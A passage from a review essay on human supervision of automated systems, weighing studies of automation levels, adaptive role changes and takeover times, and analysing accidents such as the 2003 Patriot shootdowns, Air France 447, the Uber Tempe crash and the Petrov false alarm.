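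Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave the operators' ratings too little weight. Licensed operators may well notice a difficulty before it shows in their performance. But they may also simply expect to feel less involved when software does more. The ratings are a reason to keep looking for the effect, but they don't establish that anyone performed worse.

The last objection is that, with only eight crews, the study could have missed a real loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's finding that automation did no harm therefore can't rule out the lumberjack effect in control rooms. But anyone who wants to base a control room's design on that effect needs evidence that it occurs there, and null results from eight crews don't provide it.

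In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and still concluded that designers lack evidence for the effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which seems fairer.

### Refining the scales or dropping them

David Kaber, who ran several of the original experiments, agrees that their results conflict. He still wants to keep the levels, partly because designers find them handy and partly because researchers have no better replacement ready, but he thinks the scales need more detail. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he argues that a useful design framework must describe how people respond to each level, and gives the example of specifying the SAE driving levels more fully.

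Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers will ever have enough data for this. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines needed large amounts of human performance data that did not exist and probably never would. More detailed levels would need even more data. They also reject the argument about a replacement, because an unreliable prediction can mislead a designer whether or not a better one is available.

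Wickens takes a middle position and would address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. In a 2021 talk for NASA, he said that transparency, meaning a display that shows what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems after a failure. That is plausible, although Onnasch and her colleagues found no effect of display design in their pool, which was too small for a good test. If a good display can offset the drawbacks of more automation, two systems at the same level may fail very differently, which makes the level a weaker guide to how a system will fail.

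### Studies since the dispute

Research on nuclear procedures continues to give mixed results. The nuclear engineer Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for emergencies. Operators performed better and had a lower workload with the more automated procedures, but their situation awareness was lower. This fits the trade-off and contradicts the Halden result on awareness. Hall and colleagues (2023), at Idaho National Laboratory, found only partial support for their predictions about computer-based procedures. Some of the benefits appeared with procedures that displayed plant readings but had no built-in controls, which is hard to reconcile with a steady improvement as automation increases.

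Pooled studies of driving suggest that the effects of automation depend partly on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who took up other tasks had lower situation awareness than manual drivers, both with adaptive cruise control and in cars that did nearly all the driving. But drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, while those in highly automated cars have much more opportunity to look away. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled later studies because their findings conflicted. Some had found an unsuitable level of workload in partly automated cars, and others had found about the same workload as in manual driving.

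Bakdash and colleagues found that measures of situation awareness correlate only weakly with performance, but *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) disputes that finding. If Bakdash and colleagues are right, a design that raises or lowers awareness scores may not change performance much.

### From degrees of automation to approval and override

Pooling can show whether an effect tends in the same direction across many tasks. It provides good evidence of a routine benefit for tasks that students can learn quickly, and suggestive evidence of a larger loss after a breakdown. Pooling can't correct a weakness that most of the experiments share, such as brief training or failures that come every few minutes. It also can't give the size of an effect if the original papers didn't report it.

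The 2014 results are also limited evidence about how the two supervisory roles differ. The boundary that Onnasch and her colleagues identified lies between analysing a situation and selecting an action. In the wildfire survey, the software selects the new routes whether the operator has to approve them or has twenty seconds to stop them, so both roles are on the same side of that boundary. If the explanation for the boundary is right, an approver who only accepts or rejects a finished plan may lose awareness much as an overrider does, and would benefit more from choosing among routes than from giving final approval.

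The weak link between level and performance is a problem for the scales, because a designer who knows only that a system is at level 5 or 6 cannot predict how well its operator will cope. It is also a problem for a rule such as "require approval whenever the stakes are high", if the rule assumes that a lower level keeps people more alert, and for a rule that moves the operator to a veto whenever work speeds up. Such rules may be right for particular tasks, but the pooled results don't support them in general.

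The lumberjack effect, if it holds, gives some support to the case against fixed roles, because the degree of automation that works best in routine conditions would be the wrong one after a failure. But if the role changes only after the failure, the operator is by then out of practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

A designer choosing between approval and a veto for the drones would learn more from a trial with the company's own operators and displays than from the level numbers. The trial would need to include flights in which the software proposes a bad route and flights in which an aircraft appears that the software cannot detect, because doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the other.

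## Experiments in which the role changes during the task

If people need one role in calm conditions and another under stress, a system that changes the role should do better than one that keeps it fixed. A fair test compares a changing role with the best fixed role under the same stress. Doing better than unaided manual work is not enough, because the gain may come from the automation itself. Few experiments compare a changing role with the best fixed one, and even fewer apply a stress that the designers had not planned for.

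### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptive automation, the system changes the division of work when a trigger occurs, whereas in adaptable automation the person makes the change. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) say that most researchers call both kinds "adaptive". The table shows how each kind of trigger might work in the wildfire survey.

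| Trigger | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A critical event | A light aircraft enters the area, so the drones replan without waiting for approval | Someone must have anticipated the event |
| Measured performance | The operator misses two alerts in a row | A person who mostly watches does little that software can measure |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate and eye movements suggest overload | Readings can rise and fall within seconds |
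| A model of the task | The model predicts overload whenever three drones need new routes | It treats all operators alike |
| The operator's choice | The operator presses a button marked "replan without me" | It adds a task when the operator may be busiest |

Designers can also combine triggers, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another.

A change of role is itself an action, so the operator can supervise it either in the loop or on the loop. The software can propose to take over and wait for approval, or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. O'Hara and Higgins report Inagaki and Sheridan's view that people may accept a machine that takes authority to do what they have failed to do. Inagaki and Sheridan expect more resistance when the machine stops people from doing what they want. A driver who has not noticed a stopped car will probably be glad of automatic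 braking, but a driver who is trying to overtake may fight a system that blocks the lane change.

### Changing roles on a schedule

The simplest way to trigger a role change is by time. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested whether the level of automation or its timing mattered more. People controlled a changing process while watching a gauge. Automation helped with the main task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and people did the task manually for the rest. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports thirty participants.

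The level of automation largely determined how well people performed and understood the main task, while the share of time under automation largely determined how heavy the work felt and how well they monitored the gauge. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload.

A designer could not simply combine the best level of automation with the best timing. Overall, performance was best at the batch processing level, in which the person queues up actions for the computer, and when automation was always on. But batch processing was not the best level when automation was always on.

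The switches in this experiment came at set times, regardless of how busy the person was. The results therefore apply to regular alternation and provide little evidence about whether a system can respond to stress.

Regular alternation may still help keep a supervisor alert. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used a task like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments, with software that sometimes missed a fault on a gauge. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Other participants left the gauges to the software throughout.

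Everyone missed many faults at first. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had changed roles caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, count this among the evidence that changing roles can partly counteract complacency.

This is good evidence against leaving a person to monitor without a break, and it supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short manual period in every shift. But the group that followed a timetable improved without any measurement of how its members were doing, so a designer could get this benefit by planning the changes in advance. The participants had also practised finding this kind of fault.

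### Help for people who miss changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) is the study closest to the wildfire case. Sixteen young adults each supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had six seconds to identify each of twenty targets in the drone's pictures. They also answered radio messages and decided what to do whenever the ground vehicle stopped. Eight times in each mission, an icon on their map jumped to a new place, and they had to press a key if they noticed.

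In a preliminary experiment, participants missed most of the jumps. They noticed 35 percent while they were working on the drone's targets, and only 13 percent when a jump coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle.

In the main experiment, every participant worked under three arrangements. One had no automation. In another, software took over identifying targets halfway through the mission. In the third, adaptive arrangement, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps.

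| Measure | No automation | Help for everyone | Help only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed about a third more jumps under the adaptive arrangement than when everyone got help. The paper also gives this gain as 54 percent, which does not match its figures. People also rated their workload lower and answered more radio messages under the adaptive arrangement, but the difference in the situation questions was not statistically significant.

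The two arrangements rarely differed in practice, which weakens these results as support for adaptive automation. Each person flew four adaptive missions, 64 in all, and the software took over in 60 of them, including all the busier ones. So in nearly every adaptive mission, people got the same help, at the same moment and with the same announcement, as they did when everyone got help. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the people who had not received help.

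The benefit therefore cannot have come mainly from withholding help from people who were coping. It may be due to chance or to some other difference between the missions. The experiment shows clearly that the software helped, but is much weaker evidence that tying the help to performance made it more useful. Parasuraman and colleagues also predicted that the adaptive arrangement would help most under heavy load, but they did not find this.

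Four jumps are also too few to judge anyone reliably. If each jump is independent, a person who notices half of all jumps has a 31 percent chance of noticing fewer than two out of four, and would get help. A person who notices only a quarter has a 26 percent chance of noticing at least two, and would not get help. A longer test would be more accurate, but this one took two and a half minutes, and a failing drone battery leaves the wildfire operator only three minutes.

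The researchers fully expected the stress, having used the preliminary experiment to choose the workload and then to help set the threshold for assistance. The software could also take over only once per mission and never handed the task back, so the experiment did not test repeated switching.

### Reading overload from the body

A human on the loop may do nothing visible for long periods, so a trigger based on performance has little to measure. Hancock and colleagues explain how physiological signals can provide the missing information. Sensors record brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. Software learns to recognize the patterns that accompany overload by training on recordings of the same operator, or of similar people, under known conditions. It then estimates the operator's state continuously and triggers assistance when it detects overload.

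Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, tested such a system with people supervising simulated drones. Help triggered by the signals improved performance. The improvement was greater when the researchers set the task's difficulty for each person than when they used the group's average, and greater than when help came at random times.

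The random comparison makes this better evidence for well-timed help than the 2009 experiment, because it separates the effect of the timing from the effect of the help itself. It still doesn't show that changing the role beats a fixed role, because a designer could also leave the help on throughout. The software was also trained to recognise overload on the same kind of task it later monitored. An operator whose heart is racing because a colleague has been hurt might produce similar signals but need quite different help.

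### When the operator makes the choice

With adaptable automation, the operator orders each change of role and so always knows who ordered it. But O'Hara and Higgins report that operators sometimes choose not to use the controls for making these changes because using them would add to their work.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two kinds. Participants analysed images from simulated drones, with the level of automation set either by the participants themselves or by the system according to their performance. Setting the level themselves increased participants' workload, but they noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions. This suggests that some extra work may be worthwhile if it keeps the operator involved, but it is only one experiment, and Hancock and colleagues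 still listed the question as unresolved in 2013.

The nuclear industry has mostly let operators decide how much to automate. EDF thought fixed levels of automation were a poor match for the varying demands of running a plant, so it built a prototype control system called FITNESS that let operators choose during the work how much of a procedure to automate. EDF's reasoning is close to the general argument against fixed roles. It implemented the system on a plant simulator, but O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of how well it worked.

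### How long drivers take to resume control

Driving provides the most measurements of how long a change of role takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Average takeover times were typically around three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were using a handheld device or doing another task that needed their eyes. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, the car alerted them with sound or vibration, or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

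The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that the averages are too optimistic, because a participant may face several takeover requests in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car may go months before the first one.

Average takeover times also obscure how long some drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds.

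Some of these drivers would surely have responded faster in an emergency, but a fast response is not necessarily a good one. Takeover time usually ends when the driver brakes, steers or switches off the automation, but the driver may need longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

Most of these studies also assume that the car can detect when the driver needs to take over. This assumption is reasonable for a planned motorway exit or a known type of roadworks. If the car doesn't detect a hazard, it makes no request, and the measured times don't apply.

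### People and AI systems trading places

Recent work has studied role changes with AI partners, but not yet in a way that tests fixed roles. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) used a form of chess in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which piece of that type to move and where. Twenty-one players chose their role on every turn, and a chess program of intermediate club strength took the other.

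Over more than 1,100 choices, players usually kept the role they had. When they switched, their next moves tended to be weaker. This does not show that switching caused the weaker moves, since players may have switched because the position was already difficult. The experiment also had no group that kept one role for the whole game.

Many players felt they had more control as the brain, even though the program made the move. Someone who limits the options can have more influence than the one who makes the final choice, which was also one of the objections to ranking levels of automation.

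Nargund and colleagues also trained software to predict a switch using the player's gaze and the state of the game. It scored 0.56 on a measure where random guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction would score 1. A system that changed a supervisor's role based on these predictions would often be wrong.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, mainly propose a method for dividing a shared task, such as putting tools in a drawer, between a person and a robot. The person does whichever step they like, and the robot picks another. A camera tracks what the person is handling so the robot keeps out of the way. A language model turns spoken requests into numbers that make the robot more or less likely to choose a step. If the person makes a mistake, correcting it becomes the robot's top priority.

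Merlo and colleagues report that, in a test with fourteen people, the method made working with the robot intuitive and engaging without making the work feel harder. These results describe people's experience, not how the pair copes under stress. The robot works from a file that lists every step and which steps must come first, so it would have no plan for an event outside the list.

### The costs of switching

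The most dangerous misunderstanding is about what happens when the operator does not respond. Suppose the wildfire software normally waits for approval but switches to a twenty-second countdown when the operator is busy. An operator who misses the switch may leave a doubtful route on the screen, thinking that nothing will happen until they press "approve". Twenty seconds later the drones fly it. An operator who misses the switch back may wait for the drones to start a route that still needs approval.

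Such mistakes are likely. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know one has happened, especially in systems with many modes. Clear signals can help. In an experiment that Hancock and colleagues describe, sounds and visual cues about changes in automation improved people's control of a remote vehicle and reduced their loss of situation awareness. For the drones, a designer could also avoid the worst case by keeping the meaning of silence fixed for each action and varying only how much help the operator gets.

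The rapid switching back and forth that Inagaki warned about is a particular risk with bodily signals because they fluctuate quickly. Engineers can set separate thresholds for starting and stopping help, or a minimum time between changes. Both remedies make the system slower to react when conditions really change.

Even a correct change can distract the operator, and help that arrives at the wrong time can add to the demands on them. O'Hara and Higgins warn that performance may dip just after an automatic change because the operator is disoriented.

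The handover may also come when the person has the least time for it. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators can choose among three levels of automation for normal plant operations. If the automation system detects an abnormal condition or a major change, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor, it returns to manual. This is sensible because software written for normal operation should not keep acting outside it, but the operators then regain the work just when they have an emergency to handle.

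NuScale, which designs small reactors, was planning a gentler change when O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016. After a reactor shut down, the alarm system would automatically silence its alarms, and the large display would rearrange to show information relevant to the shutdown. This would help the operators at the busiest moment without requiring them to take over or give up any decisions.

### An event the automation could not handle

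One experiment in O'Hara and Higgins's review included an event that the automation could not handle. In this 2010 study by Shaw and colleagues, students controlled three simulated drones that searched for and attacked hostile targets. Some did everything by hand. Others could choose between manual control and scripts that carried out a task such as targeting. A third arrangement added fully autonomous operation, although a person still had to approve any weapon launch.

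People tracked more targets when they had more levels to choose from, but the time they took to handle the unexpected event did not differ significantly between arrangements. They handled the event by taking manual control of the part it affected and giving more of the remaining work to the automation.

Critics of fixed roles hope for this kind of flexibility, since nobody had to write a trigger for the event. It did not make people measurably faster than those who had worked manually throughout. But the manual group had stayed in practice, so matching its speed suggests that automation had not left the others badly out of the loop, at least in a short session. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the study compared a choice of levels only with manual control. A group with one fixed level of automation might have done just as well.

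O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, and that the more limited research on automation failures is also encouraging. That is a fair reading of the results, but the experimenters chose the kinds of stress they tested. To test the argument about unforeseen conditions, one team would have to design the roles and triggers, and a second team choose the emergencies without telling the first.

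## What accident investigations show

Accidents put supervisors under stresses that no experimenter chose. Investigators then try to work out why the person did not prevent the harm. Three explanations are easy to confuse:

- *Wrong role:* the person could have prevented the accident in a different role, for instance if the system had needed their approval.
- *Poor support:* the role could have worked with better information, training or equipment.
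- *No time:* nobody could have acted in time, whatever their role.

Only the first counts directly against the role itself.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes the operator as in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they switched to it in the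 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagements.

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked one set of the codes that identify friendly aircraft. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded query, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the Patriot software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw what appeared to be a missile coming straight at them, queried it, got no answer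 and fired.

The Ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Neither specifies the point from which the time is measured, so both figures may be right. A minute is long enough to ask a neighbouring battery what it sees, but ten seconds probably is not. The British board thought even a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

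It is also unclear which role this crew had. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to automatic operation, but in the Ministry's account the crew launched the missile themselves. If so, they could have refused, but they reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as they had been trained to do.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders improvised an approval step to get a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the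 F/A-18.

That is Hawley's account. According to US Central Command, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right, the machine fired on an order that the officer meant as "prepare", and the accident is a clear example of the danger of changing a role without retraining people.

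The investigators disagreed about blame:

- The British board found that the Tornado's attackers had followed their rules of engagement. It listed contributory factors on both sides, including the classification criteria, the rules themselves, the training, the missing codes, the transponder and the aircraft's route.
- US Central Command also found that the crew had followed procedure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but traced the misidentification to the British transponder.
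- An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

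### Operators who became supervisors

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They concluded that the crews' job had gradually changed over 25 years from operating a weapon to supervising one, while training, staffing and procedures had stayed much the same. Hawley reports that nobody had worked out which tasks the automation left to people, or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this. The Army's own board criticised the training as "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

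According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft after twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles. Bainbridge predicted a similar loss of skill from automation, but here a change in training seems to have been at least as important.

Patriot operators could switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode, so their role was not fixed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control, which the operator can take back. But the choice was nearly all or nothing, because an operator had few ways to influence a single engagement once the system was in automatic mode. Reserving automatic fire for the fastest threats did not help either. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries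 were in a mode meant for ballistic missiles, which protects aircraft only if the software can tell them apart from ballistic missiles.

The Army later tested new software together with a larger command post meant to take over firing decisions from two people in a van. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. The test is more informative than another accident report because it examined an attempted remedy. But the crews had not met their training objectives, so it is unclear whether the remedy or their preparation was inadequate.

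By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he doubted that any training could make people reliable supervisors of automated systems. He still wanted automatic fire against attacks by many missiles at once, which would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This makes it fairly hard to accuse him of hindsight when he calls such accidents inevitable. But a general warning is easier to get right than a rate, and his doesn't tell us how often to expect such accidents.

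### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later, the autopilot was flying the aircraft at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. They were on the loop, but they also had to fly by hand if the autopilot stopped.

Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings disagreed. Without reliable data, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly the aircraft. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

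The pilots had more time than either Patriot crew. The faulty readings lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. They also had a procedure for flying safely without a speed reading, which was to set a known nose angle and engine power. But they received no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for much of the descent, but he kept making mostly nose-up inputs. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but none of the three pilots worked out what was wrong, and everyone on board died.

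The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, set out the causes as a sequence in its *Final Report* (2012). The probes were blocked, and control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for them, recognised the deviation from the flight path late, and then failed to recognise the stall. The agency described the control inputs as "inappropriate", according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

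The agency also looked for reasons behind the pilots' behaviour. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was misleading because it stopped at very low speeds, when the computers rejected the readings, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Taking over from the autopilot was hard for the crew in the accident, but it was possible. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews often failed to apply the procedure too, but they kept control. Better training and displays would have made the handover easier.

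### The Tempe test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software drove the car, and a safety driver was supposed to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, Streetsblog USA reports. This left one person, who usually had nothing to do, as the last protection against a software error.

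The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reports that the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system classified her as a vehicle. The system then changed the classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with the danger during that second, but the system did not alert her until about 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in takeover experiments typically needed around three seconds.

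The driver could have had more time if she had been watching the road. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second. If an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres to stop. The driver would therefore have to notice the danger roughly three seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

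The driver was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, close to the time it took participants to start monitoring poorly in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments.

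Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Although Uber made this calculation itself, after studying the crash in detail, the result suggests that better software could have prevented this death more dependably than asking the driver to pay attention.

### Which explanation each investigation supports

The table sets the main findings against the three explanations.

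| Investigation | Wrong role? | Poor support? | No time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, Tornado | Partly, because the rules and doctrine favoured early firing | Yes, mainly | No, the crew had about a minute |
| Army board, F/A-18 | Not its main concern | Yes, in training | No, the officer could have aborted the missile |
| Defense Science Board, Patriot | Yes, the system was too automatic for the conditions | Yes, in identification and shared data | Only in heavy missile attacks |
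| Hawley, Patriot | Yes, automatic mode did not suit a crowded sky | Yes, in training and design | For people who must approve shots at ballistic missiles |
| BEA, Air France 447 | No | Yes, in training and displays | No |
| NTSB, Tempe | Not directly | Yes, in oversight and safeguards | No for an attentive driver, but yes for one who waited for the alert |

Poor support is the only explanation that appears in every row of the table. The best evidence that a crew's role was wrong comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board found that Patriot crews had a largely automatic system and were trained to trust it, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

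The chance that an alarm is a real missile depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but US batteries made only eleven engagements, so 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft. At the same rate per sortie, the expected number of friendly losses in a war with 100 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties would be 0.05, and automatic fire might be the better choice. The board recommended more operator control. The calculation supports the critics' premise that the best role can change with conditions.

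An approval step might not have saved either aircraft. The Defense Science Board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The pilot was directly in control and made the same kind of mistake.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed another. The ship's captain had approved the shots. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that an earlier attack by Houthi drones and missiles had added to the strain on the crew.

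Only the Tempe driver's role stayed the same throughout, so these accidents are not straightforward evidence against fixed roles. The Air France pilots got into trouble just after the automation handed them control, and Patriot crews shot down the F/A-18 because of an improvised change in how they gave permission to fire.

### Stanislav Petrov

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a case that ended well. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation.

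Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge the warnings and report to his superiors, who would decide how to respond. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov later told interviewers that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground-based radar showed nothing. Still, he said, he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

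Several features of the role helped him:

- The satellite system could not launch anything, so a pause did not let an attack go ahead by default.
- He had minutes, not seconds.
- He had a second source of evidence that did not depend on the satellites.
- He understood the system well enough to doubt it, and he could ask whether the warning made sense as well as whether it met the criteria.

The crew that fired on the Tornado had almost none of this. They believed a missile was coming at them, their doctrine was to fire early, and they had lost their best connection to anyone with a wider view. A more thoughtful crew might not have changed much.

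If Petrov's odds were even, though, a good outcome alone is poor evidence of good judgment. A better defence of his decision is that waiting was sensible whichever way it turned out. If the missiles had been real, radar would have detected them later and his superiors would have lost some minutes, but a mistaken report could have led to nuclear war. He was also only one part of the warning system, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The story is good evidence that a person can usefully doubt a machine under great pressure, but much weaker evidence that he alone prevented a war.

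### The cases nobody investigates

Investigators start from a bad outcome, so their reports may not show how often crews prevented one. If Patriot crews in Iraq had faced 100 false alarms and correctly held their fire in 98 of them, there would have been two shootdowns to investigate. There would also have been two if the crews had faced only two false alarms and fired both times. The crews would have stopped 98 percent of the errors in the first case and none in the second, but the accident reports might look the same. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses in the 1991 war, but these don't show what share of errors crews stopped.

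Successful interventions leave fewer records. The Soviet Union kept the 1983 alarm secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his log from that night. Airlines keep better records, and the BEA could compare Air France 447 with earlier flights because pilots on those flights had reported losing their airspeed readings. Without those reports, it would have looked as if any crew would have failed as the copilots did.

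Knowing the outcome also makes the right action look obvious. The Army board thought the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to abort the missile, but the board knew which piece of evidence mattered. The officer had a few moments to decide and a screen that showed an incoming missile. A fairer test would be to show other officers the same screen, without telling them the outcome, and count how many aborted.

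Investigators must also decide where to stop looking for causes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the Tornado, argues that traditional analyses often stop at the operator because it is hard to find an earlier event that caused the operator's decision. Most of the official reports here went further and examined training, design and management. But what investigators emphasize can still depend on their own position. The British board and US Central Command both knew that the Tornado's transponder had failed, but the British treated the failure as one factor among many, while the Americans put it first.

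## Records from systems in use

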